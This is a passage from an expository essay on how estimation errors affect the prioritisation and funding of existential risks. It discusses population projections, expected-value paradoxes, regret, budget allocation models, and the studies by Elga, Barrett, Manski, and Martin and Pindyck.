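| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^12 |
| Ten billion people on Earth for a million years | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Settlement of the solar system | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

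At 20 percent risk, the correction divides the estimate for Bostrom's cautious scenario by 2.5 million and the estimate for the Milky Way by 25 billion. The Milky Way result is still enormous because Thorstad spreads the galaxy's whole population evenly over time. But those people could exist only after a long period of settlement, which humanity would be very unlikely to survive at that level of risk.

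The third correction concerns *population dynamics*. The scenarios above assume that the population stays near the most people the available space could support. Thorstad points out that most demographers expect it to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline, since people in most rich countries already have too few children to replace themselves. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have an average of 1.66 children each. In that projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no risk of extinction. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 is more than 300,000 times larger.

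The size of the future is extremely sensitive to fertility just below the replacement level. In a simplified model where two children per woman keep the population constant, each generation is F/2 times as large as the one before, where F is the number of children per woman. If G is the size of the next generation,

total future births = G / (1 − F/2)

The total is ten times G when F is 1.8 and a hundred times G when F is 1.98, so raising fertility by 10 percent makes the total ten times as large. Raising it to 2 removes the limit. No demographer can predict fertility in the year 3000 to within 10 percent. Projections for the next few decades are poor evidence about how many people will ever live, though they may be good evidence that the population will fall.

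Some groups have many children and may make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in these groups, and that children do not reliably adopt their parents' views on family size. His reply is fair for the next century or two, but over thousands of years a small group with a fertility rate slightly above replacement would outnumber everyone else.

If the population does shrink permanently, the difference in size between extinction and lesser disasters also shrinks. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden which suggests that a war or famine in the coming decades might prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would. The difference, which Parfit thought vast, would then be close to the factor of ten that an ordinary error in probability can cancel.

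Even people who expect humanity to settle other stars have to estimate how fast its population would spread. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk with spending it on health. Assuming that settlers would travel outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, he found that reducing extinction risk was better if the later risk was below about 1.34 percent a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stop for about a thousand years at each new planet until it filled up. That change alone lowers the threshold to 0.145 percent a century, about a ninth of the original.

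### A small chance of a vast future

The usual reply to Thorstad is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk will fall. The philosopher Richard Chappell adds that a funder doesn't have to be confident that it will. A safe future could be so much longer than a dangerous one that even a small chance of it can account for most of the expected value. Showing that the value is modest in some models also doesn't rule out a large value.

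Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in this century and the next, and an act removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk stays at 20 percent forever, the act is worth a tenth as much as the present century. If the risk later falls to one in a million per century, the act is worth about 16,000 times as much as the present century. Someone who gives that fall a 1 percent chance should value the act at about 160 times the present century, which is 1,600 times as much as someone who gives it no chance.

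The arithmetic is right, but the answer is proportional to a probability that people can hardly estimate. If the chance of a safe future is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the act is worth 16 times the present century. An error of 0.9 percentage points therefore changes the result tenfold, and the tournament gives no evidence that people can tell those two probabilities apart.

Chappell's reply also resembles the argument that troubled multifoliaterose, in which a strange model with a one in 100,000 chance of being right determines the decision. The time of perils hypothesis has more support than such a model, because people have removed some dangers in the past and settlements on other planets might protect humanity from a disaster on Earth. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, but a poorly supported hypothesis may still deserve a probability of 1 percent, and his calculations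 do not show that the probability should be so low that the safe future hardly matters.

### Whether anyone can tell 10^-17 from 10^-66

The same problem arises with the other factor in the product, the amount by which a donation lowers the risk. The journalist Dylan Matthews raised it in an article on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He wrote that giving $1,000 to an organisation that works on AI risk might reduce the probability of extinction by 10^-17, or by only 10^-66. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, the first donation is brilliant and the second achieves almost nothing. Matthews doubted that anyone understood the risks well enough to say which figure was right.

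Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) argues that people can at least rule out an estimate as low as 10^-66 for a donation's chance of success. He imagines that a tornado sucks up a researcher just before he switches on a dangerous AI, and that a meteorite then hits him and terrorists blow him up. On the same day, an election between two unlikely candidates ends in a tie, and the researcher wins the lottery for the second time running. Alexander multiplies rough probabilities for these events and gets about 10^-65. Anyone who gives the 10^-66 estimate is therefore claiming that this story is ten times as likely as the donation succeeding.

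Whether this answers Matthews depends on how many lives are at stake. Thorstad quotes an estimate by GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets might save a life, so $1,000 saves about a fifth of one. The donation to AI research has to lower the risk of extinction by enough to match that:

| Future lives at stake | Reduction in risk needed to match $1,000 of bed nets |
|---|---|
| 10^52 (Bostrom's larger figure) | 2 × 10^-53 |
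| 10^16 (his cautious figure) | 2 × 10^-17 |
| 3 × 10^10 (if the population declines) | 7 × 10^-12 |

If 10^52 lives are at stake, Alexander is clearly right. A probability estimate of 10^-17 could be 10^35 times too high and the donation would still be better than bed nets. But with 10^16 lives, a probability of 10^-17 is slightly too low, while 10^-16 is high enough. The donor then has to distinguish between probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, which stories about tornadoes don't help with.

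Alexander also argues that people should not keep adding zeroes to a probability until it gives the answer they wanted. That is good advice, and it applies equally to estimates of the number of future lives. A donor who can choose between 10^16 and 10^52 can justify almost any donation. Both figures leave out any chance that the donation increases the risk.

### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined, even if the future is certain to be finite, in which case no figure for it would be correct.

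He begins with a puzzle called the Pasadena game. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. But if one positive term is followed by two negative ones, and the pattern repeats, the same terms sum to about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The possible outcomes of a gamble have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

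Nobody is likely to play the Pasadena game, but Wilkinson thinks that humanity's future may have the same property. Suppose people eventually live in many settlements so far apart that no single disaster can reach them all. Each settlement has a chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding another. Life in them could turn out to be good on the whole or bad. In this model, the probability density of a future with total value v is

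p(v) = a / |v|^1.5

where a is a constant and v can be positive or negative. The exponent matters. The curve for cost overruns on IT projects had an exponent of 2.3, which makes extreme overruns rare enough for the average to be finite. Here, the good futures with a value of up to M contribute about 2a√M to the average. Each time M becomes a hundred times larger, that contribution becomes ten times larger, and it never levels off. The bad futures do the same in the other direction. The expected value is one infinite quantity minus another, which has no answer.

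The model may be wrong, either because nothing can grow for ever or because some disaster might destroy every settlement at once. Wilkinson accepts this, but we don't know that the model is wrong, and if it has any chance of being right, the whole calculation has the same problem. We can avoid the problem by treating small enough probabilities as zero, or by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Either way, we no longer simply multiply value by probability, at least for the largest futures.

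Wilkinson uses the difficulty to show how little the simple method can do on its own. Under that method, someone choosing between two breakfast cereals could not call them equally good, even though neither affects the distant future, because neither choice has an expected value to compare. He finds this absurd and proposes extending the theory so that it can compare such options. He also considers theories that allow for risk aversion, which can avoid the problem but may weaken the case for prioritizing the far future.

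### When the value of the future cancels

The value of the future is the least well known of these inputs. Estimates of how many people will live range from about 3 × 10^10 to 10^52, a factor of more than 10^41. Published probabilities for the same catastrophe differ by at most a factor of 17,000 in the examples from Aird's database, and even the change in the survey question changed the answers by a factor of less than a million.

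A funder comparing two extinction risks can nevertheless ignore most of this uncertainty. On Thorstad's model, an act that removes a fraction f of the risk from one cause is worth f × b × v / r, where b is this century's risk from that cause, v is the value of a century and r is the total risk per century. For causes A and B,

value of A / value of B = (f_A × b_A) / (f_B × b_B)

Both v and r drop out of a comparison between two extinction risks. Thorstad's corrections may reduce the value of preventing an engineered pandemic two-thousandfold, but they reduce the value of preventing a nuclear extinction by the same factor. They matter for someone choosing between preventing extinction and buying bed nets, or between preventing extinction and preventing a disaster from which humanity might recover.

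Wilkinson's problem also becomes easier. In one of his cases, two options give humanity different chances of surviving to the same uncertain future. Ordinary expected value theory cannot compare them if that future's value is undefined. Intuitively, though, the option with the higher chance of survival is better if survival is better than extinction. A funder who accepts this needs to know whether the future is worth having, but not how much it is worth.

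The cancellation fails if the two risks arise in different kinds of future. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be in a safe world, where it would last another 1,000 centuries, or a dangerous one, where it would last only four more. Catastrophe A has a 1 percent chance of happening in either world. Catastrophe B has a 2 percent chance in the dangerous world and none in the safe one, perhaps because it could come only from the kind of conflict that would soon destroy humanity anyway. Both have an average probability of 1 percent, but the expected loss is about 5 centuries from A and only 0.04 centuries from B, so A is about 125 times as important.

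Thorstad makes a related point about Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the number of catastrophes and the length of the future separately, although a world with more catastrophes will usually have a shorter future. A funder comparing extinction risks should therefore ask what the world would be like if each risk were real, and how long humanity would survive in that world after escaping the risk. If the answers are similar for each risk, the funder can ignore the value of the future and focus on p and f.

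## Dividing resources between risks when the estimates may be wrong

A funder who has estimated p and f for several risks still has to divide a budget between them. How much an error in p or f changes that division depends on whether the hundredth million dollars spent on a risk does as much good as the first.

### Constant returns and regret

If each extra dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the last, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the risk where a dollar does the most good. Suppose a million dollars saves 10 lives in expectation when spent on catastrophe A and 1 life when spent on catastrophe B. Moving a million dollars from A to B then loses nine lives in expectation, however much A has already received. An error in the estimates doesn't change the plan unless it is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two risks, in which case the whole budget moves to the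 other one.

The loss just past the threshold is small. *Regret* is the value lost by acting on a mistaken estimate instead of the true one. If a million dollars spent on B would really save 11 lives, the funder has put every dollar in the wrong place, but the regret is only one life per million dollars, or an eleventh of what the money could have achieved. If it would really save 100 lives, the regret is 90 lives per million dollars, or nine tenths.

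The regret also has an upper limit. Let E be the factor by which the errors favour the option the funder chose over the one that is really best. The chosen option had the higher estimate, so the best option can be better by a factor of at most E, and

share of the value lost is at most 1 − 1/E

Errors that combine to 10 percent can waste at most about 9 percent of the money's value, while a combined factor of two can waste half and a factor of ten can waste 90 percent. The actual loss depends on how close the two estimates were to each other. Suppose a funder picks A after estimating that it is ten times as good as B. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of 11, B is actually 1.1 times as good as A, and the funder loses an eleventh of the value. A funder who estimates a near tie and picks B loses nine tenths if A is actually ten times as good.

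E is an error in marginal value, however, and it can be much larger than the error in an input if the calculation amplifies errors. If marginal value varies with the cube of an input, an error of 30 percent in that input makes E about 2.2 and can waste 54 percent of the value, compared with 23 percent if marginal value is proportional to the input. Thresholds can cause even larger losses. If a funder overestimates a problem's difficulty by 22 percent, wrongly concludes that it is beyond the budget and turns to a problem a tenth of its size, the funder loses nine tenths of the value.

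### Logarithmic returns

The division changes more gradually if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds the same expected progress. Let T be the total budget, x the amount spent on A, and W the weight of each catastrophe, meaning the value gained when spending on it grows by a given proportion. Then

total value = W_A × ln(x) + W_B × ln(T − x)

The total is highest when another dollar would add the same value if spent on either risk, which means W_A / x = W_B / (T − x). The best shares are therefore proportional to the weights. If A's weight is ten times B's, A gets 91 percent and B gets 9 percent. If B's weight is actually 1.5 times what the funder thought, the best shares are 87 and 13 percent, so correcting the error moves only 4 percent of the budget.

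In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar rule from a different starting point. He conjectures that people who know the benefits of solving each problem but not its difficulty should work on all the problems at once, dividing resources in proportion to the benefits. He also warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

Under logarithmic returns, we can express regret as the cut in the budget that would have done the same damage:

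| True weights of A and B | Funder's split | Best split | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1.5 | 91:9 | 87:13 | 0.8% |
| 10 and 10 | 91:9 | 50:50 | 43% |
| 10 and 1 | 50:50 | 91:9 | 32% |

The 1.5-fold error loses almost no value, but the tenfold error in the second row loses a lot. Under constant returns, the tenfold error would have been harmless, because the two options are equally good and any split of the money between them achieves the same total. With logarithmic returns, underfunding one option misses its cheapest opportunities.

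### When a donor should choose one risk

These shares describe the total spending on each risk, but most donors add only a little to what others have already spent. If others have spent z on a risk with weight W, another dollar adds W / z. Suppose A's weight is 10 and it has received $400 million, while B's weight is 1 and it has received $50 million. Another $1 million adds 0.025 units of value if it goes to A and 0.02 if it goes to B. A donor should give everything to A unless the donation exceeds $100 million, because once A has received $500 million, another dollar adds the same value whichever risk it goes to.

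In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) makes the general argument for concentrating resources. He considers someone who plans to give to both the aid agency CARE and the American Cancer Society. Learning that a stranger has given to CARE should not change where this person's first gift goes. Their own first gift to CARE should not change where their second goes either, because that gift has hardly reduced the problem CARE works on. Landsburg argues that this holds even for donors who don't know enough to be sure which charity is better, because their first gift already reflected their best guess and nothing has happened since to change it.

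*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. If total value is a smooth function of what each charity receives, then for small gifts x1, x2 and so on it is close to a straight line:

total value ≈ value now + g1 × x1 + g2 × x2 + …

Here g is the value that another dollar adds at each charity, so the sum is highest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest g. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this fails when the donor gives a very large amount or the charity is very small, because the gift itself then lowers g. The theorem also assumes a smooth function with no thresholds, so it does not cover a project that achieves nothing until it is fully funded.

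Felix Salmon's *On giving to charity* instead disputes the assumption that a donor has a fixed total to divide. Someone who would give $100 to one charity might give $150 if they could support two, and the recipients could then be better off even if the second charity is somewhat worse. This is a fair point about how people behave, but it does not apply to a foundation that has already set its budget.

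Small donors who give everything to one risk are far more sensitive to errors than the field as a whole. In the example, A's weight is ten times B's, but the reversal threshold for the next million is 1.25 because A has already received eight times as much money. If B's weight is really 1.5, another million adds 0.03 when given to B, and the donor should switch completely. A donor who stays with A forgoes a sixth of that value.

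If large funders had already divided their money in proportion to the weights, the next dollar would do equal good on either risk. A tiny error in the estimated difficulty of one sub-problem could then decide where a donor should give, even if one catastrophe were ten times as large as the other, but the choice would hardly matter. If the funders had all made the same big mistake, such as underestimating B's weight tenfold and funding it accordingly, the choice would matter a great deal. A donor who noticed could do ten times as much good per dollar as they do.

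### Surviving several extinction risks at once

Adding up the value of work on separate risks is slightly wrong for extinction, because avoiding one extinction achieves little if another follows. Humanity has to survive every risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a budget in this case. Their model multiplies the chances of surviving each risk:

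chance of surviving everything = (s1 + a1 × v1) × (s2 + a2 × v2) × …

For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it without further spending, v is the amount spent on it, and a is how much each unit of money raises the chance of survival, which Elga and colleagues call the risk's *addressability*. They assume that the risks are independent and that no budget is large enough to eliminate any of them.

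To find the best division, write each factor as a × (s/a + v). The values of a multiply to a constant, which no division of the money can change, so only the product of the terms s/a + v matters. These terms have a fixed sum, because the budget is fixed, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are as equal as possible. The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest s/a. Once that risk's total, s/a + v, has risen to the level of the next lowest, the two should share the money, and so on. If the budget reaches k risks and c stands for s/a, each of them receives

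v = T/k + (average c of the funded risks − its own c)

This is the same as dividing money under logarithmic returns between risks of equal weight, when each has already received an amount c.

Suppose the budget is 1, the chance of surviving each of two risks is 60 percent without spending, and a is 0.3 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Then c is 2 for the first and 2.4 for the second. The first risk's c is 0.2 below the average of 2.2, so that risk should get 0.5 + 0.2, or 70 percent of the money, and the second should get 30 percent. This split raises the chance of surviving both from 36 percent to 54.7 percent. A budget of less than 0.4 would go entirely to the first risk because it could not raise that risk's total to 2.4, so a small donor should still choose one.

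The next table shows what happens if the funder keeps to the 70:30 split but the first risk's addressability is lower than estimated:

| True a of the first risk | Best split | Survival with the best split | Survival with 70:30 | Regret in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70:30 | 54.68% | 54.68% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50:50 | 52.56% | 52.31% | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 20:80 | 51.20% | 49.95% | 1.25 |
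| 0.15 | 0:100 | 51.00% | 47.59% | 3.41 |
| 0.03 | 0:100 | 51.00% | 41.92% | 9.08 |

If the true figure is 0.25, the funder has overestimated it by a fifth and put a fifth of the budget toward the wrong risk, but this lowers the chance of survival by only a quarter of a percentage point. Near the best split, moving money from one risk to the other changes the chance of survival very little, and the loss grows with the square of the amount misplaced. With a tenfold error, the funder loses about 60 percent of the 15 percentage points that the money could have added.

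Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe are multiplied, a small increase in a low chance can be worth more than a large increase in a higher one. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9 percent more than doubles the chance of surviving both, to 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.4), while raising the second to 80 percent only doubles it, to 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.8).

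In the terms used for marginal value, a is p × f and s is 1 − p, so ranking risks by the lowest s/a means ranking them by the highest

f × p / (1 − p)

The odds of the catastrophe, p/(1 − p), replace the probability p in the usual formula. If f is the same, a risk of 99.9 percent deserves ten times the priority of a risk of 99 percent, so an error of 0.9 percentage points can cancel a tenfold difference in f. Few people think any extinction risk is that high. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, where the odds are 1.11 times the probability, and the two are even closer for his other risks. On estimates like his, a funder can rank risks by p × f with almost no error.

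### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people follow the rule. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to imagine directing an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each person received six of 120 problems. Each problem described three disasters, how likely each one was, and how much spending the entire $100 million budget on it would reduce its probability. The participants then divided the money to minimise the chance that any disaster would happen.

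In the first experiment, the 783 people who finished and passed an attention check divided the money more evenly than they should have. Their splits averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness that runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.1, when all three get equal shares. The best splits averaged 0.83.

The participants correctly gave more money to risks that responded better to it, but they did not give enough to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model with one weight for addressability and another for the chance of survival. The weights were 2.98 and 3.63 for the best splits, and 2.39 and 0.97 for the participants' splits. The participants therefore gave addressability about four fifths of the weight they should have, and the chance of survival about a quarter.

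The second experiment used the same problems with different wording. For 797 people, the researchers described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. For another 492, they also stated the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which saved them the hardest part of the arithmetic. Neither change improved the splits. Stating the factor may have confused people, since 59 percent failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other two groups. Across the three groups, 2,072 people passed.

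A split can be far from the best one and still lower the chance of survival only slightly. In the earlier case, an equal split gives a 54.4 percent chance of survival, only 0.3 percentage points less than the best split. The evenness may also partly reflect averaging. Elga and colleagues describe it as a bias in mean allocations, and a mean can look even when different people favour different risks. The neglect of low survival chances is a clearer mistake, but it matters most in problems like those in the experiment, where the researchers drew the chances at random from between 1 and 99 percent. It would do little harm when survival chances are above 90 percent, as they are in most published estimates.

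The participants were also laypeople, and Elga and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers might do better and that real returns usually diminish. They suggest showing decision-makers several plans for the whole budget, each with its effect on the total risk. This seems useful whether or not returns diminish, because decision-makers then don't have to work out how the separate projects combine.

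### Paying for information first

A funder who doubts an estimate can spend part of the budget on improving it before allocating the rest. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies this idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). The funder first decides whether to pay for research, then chooses a project, using the results if there are any. The *value of perfect information* is how much better the funder expects to do by learning the truth before choosing, and it is the upper limit on what any study is worth.

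Suppose a funder has $100 million and returns are constant. Each million saves 1 life if it goes to catastrophe B. Spent on A, it saves 10 lives if a certain sub-problem is as easy as hoped, but only 0.2 lives if that sub-problem is fifty times harder. If the funder thinks both are equally likely, A saves 5.1 lives per million on average and is the better choice. Someone who knew the truth would choose A half the time and B the other half, saving 5.5 on average. If the funder spends a share x of the budget on finding out, the research breaks even when

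(1 − x) × 5.5 = 5.1

This gives an x of about 7 percent, so a perfect study is worth at most $7 million. It is worth so little because choosing A by mistake loses only 0.8 lives per million, a loss worth risking for the chance to save 10.

The funder should pay much more for a study if the options look about equally good. If the chance that the sub-problem is easy is only 8 percent, A saves 0.98 lives per million dollars on average and B saves 1. Knowing whether the sub-problem is easy or hard would raise the average to 1.72, so a perfect study is worth up to $42 million. But if the hard case were only five times worse than the easy one, so that A saved either 10 lives or 2, a study would be worthless because the funder would choose A whatever the study found.

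Real studies are imperfect. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the sub-problem is easy or hard. When the chance that it is easy is 8 percent, the study is still worth up to $30 million. When the chance is 50 percent, the study is worth nothing, because even after a discouraging report the sub-problem has a 20 percent chance of being easy, and A still saves 2.16 lives per million on average.

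Barrett measures the value of research by its effect on the cost of reducing risk, so that nobody has to put a price on the lives that a catastrophe would end. Research breaks even when the best project found with its help, including the cost of the research, removes as much risk per dollar as the best project known before:

most to pay for research = old cost × (risk removed after / risk removed before) − new cost

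Suppose the best known project costs $100 million and removes 0.01 percentage points of risk. If research finds a project that removes 0.03 points for the same price, the research was worth up to $200 million. Before the research, the funder would average this value over everything the research might find. Barrett assumes the funder can spend as much as is worthwhile. A funder with only $100 million could pay at most about $67 million for the same discovery, provided a third of the new project removes a third as much risk.

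Barrett also recommends estimating all the risks together. Food stockpiles, for example, would help after either an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so someone who studied only asteroids would undervalue the stockpiles.

Small donors have less reason to do research themselves, because a study costs the same however little they plan to give. If $42 million is a fair price for information about a $100 million decision, someone giving $1,000 should spend no more than $420. According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), the economists Bennett and DiLorenzo argued that donors' ignorance makes the market for charitable giving work poorly. Donors still have a reason to search, according to the same passage, because more information lets them get more for their money. Donors can also share the cost of research by relying on a charity evaluator such as GiveWell.

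Research is worth doing only if it could change the decision and its results arrive in time. If a deadline is close, the delay may do more harm than the mistake the study would have prevented.

### Spreading money without trusted probabilities

The calculation of a study's value used a probability that the sub-problem is easy. The economist Charles Manski studies how officials should choose when they have no credible probabilities. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski 2009) is about planners who have to choose a treatment for a group of similar people without knowing which treatment is better. He recommends the *minimax-regret* rule, which means choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

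Suppose A might be better than B by as much as g per million dollars, or worse by as much as h. If a share d of the money goes to A, the regret is (1 − d) × g in the first case and d × h in the second. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, so

share for A = g / (g + h)

If a million dollars saves 1 life through B and either 10 or 0.2 through A, then g is 9, h is 0.8, and A should get 92 percent of the money. With that split, the largest possible regret is about 0.7 lives per million dollars, compared with 9 if all the money went to B.

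Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares this to an investor who diversifies. If everyone gets the same treatment, everyone may get the worse one. Splitting people between treatments A and B guarantees that some get the worse one but prevents everyone from getting it. Manski prefers this rule to *maximin*, which chooses the plan with the best worst case. In the example, maximin would put everything into B, because B's worst case is 1 life saved per million.

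Neither rule uses the probabilities of the cases, which is a serious weakness when the funder has some idea of them. If the chance that A's sub-problem is easy is 1 percent, A saves 0.3 lives per million on average, and the 92:8 split saves only about a third as many lives as B alone. The minimax-regret rule also gives heavy weight to extreme possibilities. If a funder accepts that A might save 1,000 lives per million, A's share rises to 99.9 percent, however unlikely that is. The rule is reasonable when evidence limits how good or bad each option could be but doesn't show which case is more likely.

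*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a related argument for equal shares, based on work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal on investment. When the uncertainty about every option is high and similar, dividing money evenly comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. The post adds that doing nothing is just another option, so deep uncertainty is a poor reason to spend nothing. But this does not justify ignoring a known difference. If A is ten times as good as B and returns are constant, an even split loses 45 percent of the value of giving everything to A.

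A planner who spreads resources across several policies can also learn which one works and shift resources towards it. Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*. It works less well for a final result such as survival, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. It is more useful for sub-problems. For example, a funder who supports three ways of making a vaccine will usually learn within a few years which are failing.

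A funder with a small budget and usable probabilities does not need to spread money across risks for the sake of caution. Other people's donations already cover the other risks, and the funder adds the most expected value by concentrating on the risk where the money is estimated to do the most good. The funder should first adjust each estimate for its unreliability, or they will tend to choose the risk with the most inflated estimate.

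### Projects large enough to change the economy

Government projects can be so large that paying for one changes the value of the next. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government may then be wrong to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption, the total of what people use and enjoy. Society values consumption C at −1/C, so losing a dollar hurts four times as much after consumption has halved. If only one catastrophe threatened, society would give up as much as 33 percent of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If the other were also coming, society would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent the first, because a further loss hurts more when people will already be poorer. To prevent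 both, it would give up as much as 60 percent, which is less than twice the 40 percent it would give up to prevent one.

Suppose preventing either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project seems worthwhile by itself, since society would pay up to 40 percent. But after preventing the first, society would pay at most 33 percent of what remains to prevent the second, so it should prevent one and accept the other. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but compared with preventing only one, it is equivalent to losing about 2.5 percent of consumption.

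For more than two catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert the benefit and cost of each project into proportional changes in welfare, written B and K. The best set of projects is the one with the largest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) / product of the (1 + K)'s

Benefits add while costs multiply, so each project raises the ratio of benefit to cost that the next one must reach. A society that is going to prevent catastrophe 1 should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if B2 / K2 is greater than 1 + B1.

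Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also go wrong. In one example, catastrophe 1 has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while catastrophes 2 and 3 each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The formula gives 1.33 for preventing only the first and 1.37 for preventing all three. The best plan, at 1.41, is to prevent only the second and third, even though the first is the best single choice. Under the welfare assumption used in this example, preventing all three instead is equivalent to losing 3 percent of consumption. Doing nothing is equivalent to losing 29 percent, so the order of the projects matters much less than starting on them.

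Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to rough estimates for seven catastrophes. The best set to prevent depends on *risk aversion*, a measure of how quickly an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. When it is 2, as in the earlier examples, the government should prevent a severe virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. When it is 4, with the same probabilities and sizes, the government should add the climate catastrophe and drop bioterrorism and storms. Society would be willing to pay about as much to prevent the climate catastrophe as bioterrorism in the first case, but more than twice as much in the second, because the climate catastrophe is rarer but far more severe. By Martin and Pindyck's figures, however, preventing all seven would cost only 1 or 2 percent of consumption more than it should.

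Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works if the projects are small and few. It also works if risk aversion is 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the consumption. But many small projects can have the same effect as one large one. With a great many possible catastrophes, if preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, and risk aversion is 2, a government should prevent only 17 of them. A foundation with $100 million has far too little money to reach this limit.

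Their model concerns disasters that leave people alive but poorer, where removing one danger makes removing the next less urgent. The American Economic Association, in a summary of the paper, gives the example of an asteroid defence that loses some of its value once society has eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change. With extinction risks, removing one danger makes removing the next more valuable. If an asteroid defence raises the chance of surviving an impact by 30 percentage points, and humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving everything else, the defence adds 18 points to humanity's overall chance of survival. If other work raises that 60 percent to 90, the same defence adds 27 points.
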